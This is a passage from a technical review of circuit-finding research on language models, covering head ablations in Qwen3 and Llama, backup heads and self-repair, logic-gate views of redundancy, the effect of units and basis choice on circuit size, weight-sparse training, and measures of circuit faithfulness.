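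Under mean ablation, removing any single head from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and the head with that effect was one of the two that classify the new sentence. Removing the most important reader lowered it by 0.09 nats. But removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Removing 24 brakes together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. These figures come from prompts that were not used to select the heads.

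In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of the 288 heads in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, and for 271 of them the change was 0.03 nats or less. A search for individually important heads would have found none. Gao and Gao then took the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most and removed them together. The margin rose by 1.90 nats, about sixteen times the largest individual effect, whereas removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.12. The result depends on the prompt, though. With six examples instead of twelve, removing the 24 heads raised the margin by only 0.57 nats, and removing the twenty readers had no detectable effect.

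Some steps in Qwen3-4B are concentrated in a few components. The two heads that classify the new sentence account for 40% of the effect of swapping that sentence for one of the other class. So the study shows support only for some steps being spread over many weak components, chiefly writing the classes, reading the labels and braking.

### Why one head is not enough

Gao and Gao explain the size of the populations by a limit on what one head can write. Once the scale of the final residual stream is fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from individual components. Head i can directly add at most this much to the margin:

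mᵢ ‖W⁽ⁱ⁾ Δv‖ ‖w‖ / ρ

Here mᵢ is the share of its attention that the head gives to the relevant labels, and Δv is the difference between what the two labels offer it to copy. The matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ converts what the head copies into its output, w is the direction in the residual stream that favours the right label over the wrong one, and ρ is the scale of the stream. In practice, no head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats. If no contribution exceeds β, a margin of M needs at least M/β heads, rounded up. For a margin of 1.3 nats, that gives

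⌈1.3 / 0.2⌉ = ⌈6.5⌉ = 7

Six heads at full strength would supply only 1.2 nats.

On the twelve-example prompts for which Gao and Gao broke the answer down by component, the average margin was 0.68 nats. A single head can contribute at most 0.2 nats, so at least four heads are needed to supply that margin. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by 1.33 nats, from 0.68 to about −0.65. A head can contribute up to 0.4 nats to this change by going from +0.2 to −0.2, so the minimum is again four, as Gao and Gao note. The model used far more than four heads, since 14 supplied only half of the change and it took 46 to supply 80%.

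The limit also applies only to what a head writes directly to the logits, and the readers mostly act through other components. Of the 0.68 nats, the attention heads of the last six layers directly supplied 0.66 and the reader layers only 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. Gao and Gao followed the output of twenty readers and found that about a third of its effect reached the logits directly. The rest passed through late attention heads and MLPs, which could in principle amplify the signal from a single reader. The limit therefore explains why several heads must write the answer, but not why ninety must read the labels. The task itself doesn't require that many readers either, since a tiny four-layer model that Gao and Gao trained on a synthetic version of it had only one or two.

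Weak output does not seem to be the whole explanation, because amplifying a few readers did not fully make up for removing the others. Gao and Gao tested this with three of the twenty readers, on prompts with the labels "quil" and "zorp" and on prompts with "foo" and "bar". Doubling the output of the three raised the margin by 0.40 nats for the first pair of labels and 0.25 for the second. Removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 and 0.50. With those seventeen removed, quadrupling the output of the three left the margin 0.46 and 0.44 nats below its normal level. This recovered about half of the loss for "quil" and "zorp" and an eighth for "foo" and "bar", while multiplying the output by eight made the loss larger.

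Gao and Gao conclude that the seventeen heads carry information that the three lack, but they leave open why training spread it this way. Their measurements suggest that spreading it may reduce noise. A single reader head favours matching labels by 0.2 to 0.4 nats, but its attention also varies by about 0.5 nats from one label to the next for other reasons. Amplifying one head amplifies this noise along with the signal, but adding up many heads would average the noise out if their errors differ.

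The evidence from model size is mixed. Across four Qwen3 models, the largest reader's effect shrank from 22% of the margin at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion, which suggests that bigger models spread the reading more widely. But the share of tested heads that counted as readers also fell, from 24% (70 of 288) to 16% (103 of 640).

### From 79 heads to 189

Gao and Gao also tested how well a set of heads works alone by applying resample ablation to all the other heads, using another prompt with the same pair of labels. They did this only at the final arrow, so the model processed the examples with all its heads intact. The counts below therefore include only the heads needed to read out the answer, and the whole behaviour needs more. The margins are calculated from the differences that Gao and Gao report.

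| Heads kept at the final arrow | Margin with foo/bar (nats) | Margin with quil/zorp (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 selected heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 selected heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The 79 heads recovered 49% of the margin for one pair of labels and 59% for the other. With mean ablation instead, they recovered 60% and 77%. The paper summarises these four figures as about 60%.

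Recovery below 100% normally means the set lacks something the model relies on. To find it, Gao and Gao removed the unselected heads one group of layers at a time. Removing those in the first twenty layers reduced the margin most, by 0.16 and 0.29 nats. But when they removed the 640 heads in those layers individually, 636 of the removals changed the margin by 0.02 nats or less, and adding the four strongest heads to the set barely reduced the loss. Gao and Gao attribute the loss to some six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. This is their best evidence that computation is spread over many weak components, because the loss was real and no short list of heads accounted for it.

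A low score can also be a side effect of the ablation. When Gao and Gao replaced outputs with averages over ordinary text, an earlier set of 67 heads did no better than no heads. Replacing about a thousand outputs with these averages puts the residual stream in states that later layers do not normally receive.

The set of 189 contains 110 further heads, which Gao and Gao found by using meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. On the invented labels, this set had more than twice the margin of the full model, because the unselected heads in the later layers on balance lowered the margin. Removing those in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 and 0.99 nats, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65 nats.

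Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It is complete in that it has everything needed to produce the right label, but it doesn't behave as the model does. The 189 heads are already 16% of the total, and matching the model would require more of the heads that suppress the right label.

Even a score of exactly 100% would not show that a set of heads includes every head that affects the margin. Some set of between 79 and 189 heads could match the full model's margin because the missing heads that raise the margin and the missing heads that lower it happen to cancel out.

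### Backup heads and self-repair

A part can also look unimportant because other parts make up for its loss. In the name task, Wang and colleagues (2022) found eight backup heads that compensated when the normal name movers were ablated. Before the ablation, four of the eight closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the wrong name. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which trains a network to tolerate damage.

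In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

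When a middle layer was removed, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 2.0 to the answer's logit, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6. McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and that late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In their examples, the other attention layers hardly changed.

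Researchers have since disagreed about whether backups are inactive until other components fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat them as dormant in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the name task, they found that removing the three name movers lowered the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

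Gong and colleagues prove that no score taken from single units of the intact model can reliably find backup heads, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head both have zero effect in that model. Their own method ranks heads by how much their effect increases when the main heads are removed. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The ranking was much less informative elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, it agreed with the measured amount of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

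Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and varied the strength of the signal from the most important neurons instead of deleting it. They call this strength λ. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. A later unit r then contributes approximately

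E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

to the verdict, where own_r is its contribution when λ is 0 and γ_r is a fixed slope. Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5. The unit opposes the right verdict by 1.0 in the intact model, and supports it by 0.5 once the signal is gone. It looks like a backup coming to life, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units and found reliable slopes for 68 of them, 52 of which were negative. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. They acknowledge that their fits show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in another small model, Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one by one, the backup response grew, and the heads that suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so.

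This disagreement affects how large a circuit must be to describe the intact model. A small circuit can leave out dormant backups and go wrong only when part of the model is damaged, but if the backups are always active, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, leaving them out omits part of the normal computation. Gong and colleagues reported that the name-task backups contributed 0.57 logits before any damage, which suggests that they are at least not wholly dormant.

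### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why standard searches miss redundant parts. They treat a component and its incoming edges as one of three logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

They then compare two ways of testing an edge. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one edge, as most circuit searches do. Denoising starts from a fully corrupted run and restores one edge. With two inputs, the results are as follows:

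| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output disappears | no change |
| OR | no change | output returns |
| ADDER | output falls by half | half the output returns |

In one toy circuit, B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and the output is C = B₁ + B₂. With every input on, C is 2. Corrupting A₃ alone changes nothing, because A₄ keeps B₂ on. A search that deletes edges one after another will therefore drop A₃ but then have to keep A₄, leaving five of the six edges and a perfect score. A method that ranks edges by their individual effects does worse. A₃ and A₄ both score zero, so it drops both, and C falls to 1.

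The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains only one edge from each OR gate, and chance can determine which one. Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by running the same search 30 times with different random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, Edge Pruning's results differed between runs by about 90 more edges on average when it used noising alone than when it combined both tests. Removing a circuit found with both tests also damaged the model more than removing one of equal size found with noising alone, so the combined search had captured more of the model's backups. In the name task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups.

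The classification doesn't show how much of a model is redundant. Chen and colleagues found that the proportions of the three gates depended on the search method, and they acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist. However, they also found that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates. This fits the view that computation is spread over many weak components whose effects mostly add together.

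Tests that remove one component at a time can also miss components that matter together, even if none is redundant. In Qwen3-4B, a search that deleted every early head whose removal worsens performance by less than 0.02 nats would delete almost all 640 of them, and the small losses would add up.

Groups of components can also combine additive effects with redundancy. When Gao and Gao removed the unselected heads in layers 22 and 23 one at a time, the effects on quil/zorp prompts added up to a loss of only 0.01 nats, but removing those heads together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. Some heads had seemed harmful when removed alone, but removing them no longer helped once the others were gone.

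### Whether a population is one module

Not every behaviour is spread out like this. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues gave a few neurons the values they would have for the opposite answer. Changing one neuron in Llama-3-8B, or two in each of the other three models, had an effect of 53% to 57%. On their scale, changing the entire network this way would reverse the verdict and count as 200%. The neurons thus account for a little over a quarter of a complete reversal, which is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

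A defender of modularity can accept that some behaviours depend on a population of heads but deny that this counts against modularity, because ninety heads that do the same job might be a single component spread across them. Gao and Gao take this view of their own populations, which they call circuits in the ordinary sense because each population reads and writes specific directions in the residual stream.

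The writer heads are the clearest example. For a given task, they all write the class of a sentence along a single direction. Gao and Gao added that direction by hand, at the labels and at the final arrow, in prompts whose rule the model can't normally learn. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, while random directions had almost no effect. So a list of twenty heads may be a long way to describe one number that the model stores at each label. A group like this is not sparse when the units are heads, but it could still be separable if other behaviours don't use those heads.

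The reply is weaker for the readers. An attempt to replace seventeen of them with three failed, so they aren't interchangeable copies. Their input isn't simple either. Gao and Gao found a direction that indicates whether any label has appeared twice, and adding it makes the model more likely to give a label. When they removed this direction from the inputs of twenty readers, only a quarter to a third of its effect disappeared, and they could not trace the rest.

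Which heads matter also depends on the labels. The 110 heads that Gao and Gao added matter when the labels are ordinary words. When the labels are invented, the slot-reading heads among those 110 attend in the same way but contribute little, perhaps because many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token.

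## The case that sparsity depends on the units and the training

The twenty writer heads are twenty parts if we count heads, but one part if we count directions in the residual stream. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a computation can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another, so the size of a circuit depends on the units chosen as well as on the model. They also think that training matters, because a model trained to use few connections may have much smaller circuits than an ordinary one.

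### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer has two units, x and y. The value of x is 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural, and the value of y is 1 when the sentence is in the past tense. For a plural subject in the present tense, the layer's activation is (1, 0), so only one unit is active. One can describe the same activation with axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y) / √2

v = (y − x) / √2

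In these units the activation is (0.71, −0.71), and two units are active. The model is exactly the same.

Ablation results also depend on the axes. Setting x to zero removes the plural signal. Setting u to zero leaves x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, which is half of the plural signal plus some false information about tense. An experimenter working with u and v would find that each carries part of the behaviour. Number and tense would also seem to share all their units, although x and y keep them apart. The choice of axes therefore affects separability as well as sparsity. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, a change of axes could turn one active unit into 768 weak ones of about 0.04 each.

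The residual stream has no built-in axes, because one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get essentially the same predictions. An MLP layer does have built-in axes, because it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a rotation before that step would change the result. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. This gives researchers more reason to expect a single function from a neuron than from a coordinate of the residual stream.

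### Circuits made of neurons

It therefore matters what researchers mean by a neuron. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. But they used the word for any coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream, whether or not a nonlinear function had just acted on it. An MLP layer's second matrix mixes its neurons together to produce the output, so the output's coordinates are as arbitrary as u and v.

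In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations of the neurons themselves, before the second matrix. The test has four types of sentence. In one example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They counted a neuron separately at each token position and used mean ablation.

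They first ranked units by integrated gradients, a form of the step-by-step averaging that Punzo and colleagues used. At the same faithfulness, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP outputs. The model, task and ranking method were the same, so the difference comes from the units. Circuits made of dictionary features were somewhat smaller still.

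A better way of ranking neurons, relevance patching, closed the remaining gap. *RelP* (2025) describes the method, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently. Like edge attribution patching, it multiplies the change between the two prompts by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model that holds attention patterns and other nonlinear factors at their values for the current prompt. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, each signal gets half the credit. If the signals are 2 and 3, the ordinary gradient credits each with the full product of 6, for a total of 12, whereas the half rule credits each with 3. The copy is only used to rank the neurons, and the final test uses the original model.

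With this ranking, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Arora and colleagues report that about 100 neurons are needed to control the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so even 200 is less than 0.05% of them. Circuits of dictionary features were no smaller, although they could include error terms. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern.

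| Model | Units | Units needed for subject-verb agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | coordinates of layer outputs and the residual stream | about 1,500 for half of the behaviour | Marks and colleagues |
| Pythia-70M | dictionary features and error terms | fewer than 100 for most of it | Marks and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | neuron activations inside the MLP layers | about 200 for nearly all of it | Arora and colleagues |

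The ranking method probably doesn't explain the difference between 1,500 and 200, because *RelP* reports that about 1,500 neurons account for half of the behaviour in Pythia-70M even when they are ranked by relevance patching. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Llama's MLP layers, unlike Pythia's, multiply two signals, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may let a model store more features while staying sparse.

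Some researchers still describe neuron circuits as dense and noisy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to build circuits from dictionary features. But it counts the outputs of attention and MLP modules as neurons, so its description may not apply to the activations inside an MLP layer.

Even a circuit with few neurons can have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. The neuron counts also exclude the attention heads, which kept running. So the result supports sparsity in the number of MLP neurons, but gives much less information about how simply those neurons are connected.

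In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening, suppressing or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

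Before drawing these circuits, the researchers removed 12 neurons by hand because these neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. This makes the circuits easier to read. But if the model needs those neurons for every task, the circuits overlap more than the drawings show.

### Training with few weights

Researchers can also train a model whose own units are easier to separate, rather than look for better units in an ordinary model. In the best-known attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in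 1,000 weights is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates.

Gao and colleagues tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with ".add" if a variable holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string.

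They searched for the smallest circuit for each task by learning a mask, as Edge Pruning does, but over nodes instead of edges. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The same mask applies at every token, and the method fixes deleted nodes at their average activation over the training data. At each step of the search, every node is either fully included or fully deleted. This all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.

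Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They tuned the search settings separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs per combination. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their gradients.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size mainly by its number of edges, the individual nonzero weights between its nodes. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the ratio was roughly the same at every level of task loss they tried. Ablating a sparse circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

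### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position. The model then outputs the matching closing mark.

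Each of the nine edges in this circuit is a single number. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, an edge from one head to another passes through whole matrices, and the matrix that reads the input has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights by itself. The edge counts of the two circuits, 9 and 1,041, therefore measure different things.

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, a channel that the head uses to choose where to attend, and a channel that carries what it copies. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the model. Closing strings uses only 9 of these, so the components are not completely isolated, but a researcher could inspect all 41. A neuron in a dense model has thousands of weights, which is too many to inspect. Gao and colleagues hope that someone could understand this circuit without seeing any examples of the task.

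The researchers are less hopeful about the other circuits they studied by hand. The circuit that tracks a variable's type uses seven channels with 100 edges in all. A third circuit determines whether a list should end in one closing bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and parts the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217.

The bracket circuit nevertheless led to two correct predictions about the unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model closes it only once. The model made both mistakes. As with the mistakes that Wang and colleagues predicted from the name circuit, this evidence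 doesn't depend on ablation.

These hand-drawn circuits show what a few components do for a task, but a weight can also have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked another language model to write a short rule describing those places. The weight passed if the rule predicted where it mattered in ten new samples. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. This is some evidence that sparse training gives a larger share of nonzero weights a single purpose, and having a single purpose is closer to separability than circuit size is. But most nonzero weights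 in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

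For a model of a fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues could not extend this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes doing so as a challenge. The small circuits therefore come from small models doing simple tasks. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well.

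*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes an approach that uses less compute because it starts from an already trained model. Further training removes connections between tokens in the attention layers, as long as the model's predictions do not get worse. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4% of the attention connections were enough to keep the original loss. Circuits for particular tasks then needed fewer heads and MLP layers, with up to 100 times fewer edges between them.

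### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model is more useful for understanding ordinary models if the two work in the same way. There is weak evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues compared how hard individual tokens were for different models to predict. The correlation was 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model, and 0.94 between two dense models. But the same tokens can be hard for two models to predict even if the models use different mechanisms.

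To connect a sparse model's mechanisms directly to a dense model's, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. Before each attention or MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, some forward passes start in one model and finish in the other, and their outputs are trained to match the dense model's predictions.

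The researchers then found a node in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The bridges show that researchers can use the sparse model's units to control a dense model, but not that the dense model's own computation is organised around those units.

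### A model with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited how many neurons are active at a time, rather than limiting the weights, in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token can affect the output. They intend the model as a testbed in which researchers know the right units in advance and can check whether their methods find them.

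The model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven MLP neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when all the others were set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to individual words, others respond to a character being hungry, and those in the later layers promote verbs such as "eat". For 15 further prompts, 14 circuits met the same 95% threshold with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12 neurons.

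When Korznikov and colleagues ablated only the 11 neurons, 20% of the original probability remained. So the circuit is highly faithful but incomplete, because other neurons can produce part of the behaviour without it. The circuit's small size is also partly due to the design, since only 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active at any token and each circuit has to explain just one prediction on one prompt.

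In a second experiment on this model, which is more informative about ordinary models, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. Anyone who looked only at the dense neurons would have seen a tangled computation, although it had been copied from a sparse one. This shows that dense neurons can hide sparse structure, but not that they do in ordinary models.

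Finding the hidden units is difficult even when researchers know they exist. A transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP layer, recovered the output directions of the sparse model's neurons with an average similarity of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. A dictionary trained only on the layer's output reached 0.47.

### Decomposing the weights of ordinary models

Dictionaries split up a model's activations. Parameter decomposition splits up its weights, and so may find sparse structure in an ordinary model without retraining it. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

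W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece of the matrix as a mechanism that reads information along the direction v_c and writes it along u_c. The matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied such a method to a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. It is trained to mark as few pieces as possible, but the model's predictions must hold up when any combination of unmarked pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is stricter than an ordinary circuit test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once and can miss parts that cancel each other out.

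The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads. This fits the idea that a group of weak heads may be a single mechanism when described in other units.

However, the 205 pieces don't reproduce the original model very well. The full model had a loss of 2.71, and keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also made the predictions collapse. So the model looks sparse in these units only if one accepts an approximation that loses much of what it learned late in training.

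*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them has few inputs and outputs. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits from transcoders or from a version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method when the replacements were equally accurate. Exact factorisations with dense matrices did not have the same advantage, so the gain comes from the sparse connections. But most of the tests replaced one matrix at a time, and the scores compare a circuit with the replacement model instead of the original.

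### Two readings of the 16-fold gap

OpenAI's result could mean that ordinary models are less modular than sparse ones. Dense training doesn't penalize connections, so a model may spread a computation widely even when a compact version would work as well. The post-training experiment on attention supports this reading. It uses the same units, heads and layers, before and after post-training, so the smaller circuits must come from a change in the models. It also shows that, at least in the attention layers, most of the connections were unnecessary for the model's predictions.

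Alternatively, ordinary models may be just as modular as sparse ones, but in units that researchers haven't found. The sparse model's training forces its structure to line up with individual neurons and channels, and the dense model's training does not. Counting neurons and channels in both models would then make the dense model's circuits look larger than they would in better-suited units. Arora and colleagues reduced circuit size 100-fold in an unchanged model by choosing different units, so a poor choice of units could easily produce a 16-fold gap.

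The way Gao and colleagues at OpenAI count edges may also exaggerate the difference. They prune nodes and then count every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If 30 neurons read from the same 30 coordinates in a dense model, that makes 900 edges, including any that contribute almost nothing. In a sparse model where each neuron reads from only three of those coordinates, the same number of nodes has 90 edges. Some of the gap could therefore come from useless weights that the search could not remove from the dense circuits. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

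The hypothesis of undiscovered units is hard to refute, because if one set of units gives large circuits, a defender can always propose another. If there is no limit on how complicated a unit may be, one could even define everything the model does for a task as a single unit and get a circuit of size one. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by requiring their pieces to be simple. Their method still assumes that some modular structure exists, since it takes for granted that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The evidence for that structure therefore depends on how well the model performs when they keep only the necessary pieces, and so far its performance drops substantially.

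The evidence suggests that ordinary models appear dense partly because of the units, as the neuron results show, and partly because of connections that training could have avoided. How much each contributes to the 16-fold gap is unknown. A fairer comparison would use the best available units for the dense model, remove unnecessary edges from both circuits, and measure each circuit against its original model.

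## How much of the model's output a circuit must reproduce

The size of a published circuit depends on which part of the model's output the researchers wanted to reproduce, and how accurately. The circuit can be empty if any output is acceptable, but it usually has to be the whole model if every probability must match exactly.

The resulting sizes are unsettled. Two 2026 papers by nearly the same team estimated how much of a language model is needed to reproduce its full next-token prediction. The first found that computation is generally dense, and the second, four months later, found that it is pervasively sparse.

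### What has to match

Most studies of a single task ask the circuit to reproduce the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Haklay and colleagues call this soft faithfulness. They contrast it with hard faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit's most likely token is the same as the model's and 0 if it isn't, and which they consider closer to the model's actual behaviour. The most demanding target is the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Kervadec and colleagues measure how far a circuit is from this target with the total variation distance:

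δ = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here P(v) is the probability that the full model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability that the circuit gives to it. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn Q into P. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

Suppose a model completes "She poured a cup of", and only three continuations are possible.

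| | tea | coffee | water | Logit of "tea" minus logit of "coffee" | Top token | Distance from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | tea | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.69 | tea | 0.27 |
| Circuit B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | water | 0.60 |

For circuit A, the distance is ½ (0.18 + 0.09 + 0.27) = 0.27. Both circuits make "tea" twice as likely as "coffee", as the full model does, so both are perfect if only that ratio counts. If the top token must also match, circuit B fails and circuit A passes, even though A puts more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens.

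ACDC and Edge Pruning also compare whole distributions, but with the KL divergence. Kervadec and colleagues avoid it because errors on unlikely tokens can dominate it. Suppose the full model gives a rare token a probability of 1% and the circuit gives it one in a million, while the circuit also lowers the top token from 60% to 55%. The error on the rare token adds 0.092 to the KL divergence, more than the 0.052 from the top token. In the total variation distance, the rare token adds only 0.005 and the top token adds 0.025.

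Two measures of fidelity can rank circuits of the same size differently. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method, and judges which is better mainly by how often each gives the intact model's answer. On one group of tasks with resample ablation, the circuit with the lower KL divergence from the model's full output distribution was the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. With mean ablation, the figure for one of these methods rose from 24% to 46%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

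### January 2026: computation looks dense

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It ran each model on 5,000 Wikipedia fragments averaging 20 words and looked for the part of the network that mattered for predicting the next token, which it calls a trace. Each edge in a trace is one operation on a single token's state.

Their search needs only one run of the model per fragment:

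1. Score each edge by the L1 norm of the vector it carries, which is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries.
2. Start from the last token's final state, the one that produces the prediction, and look at its incoming edges.
3. Keep every edge whose score reaches a threshold τ, and repeat the step for the states those edges come from.
4. Set all other edges to zero, run the model again, and measure the total variation distance from the original prediction.

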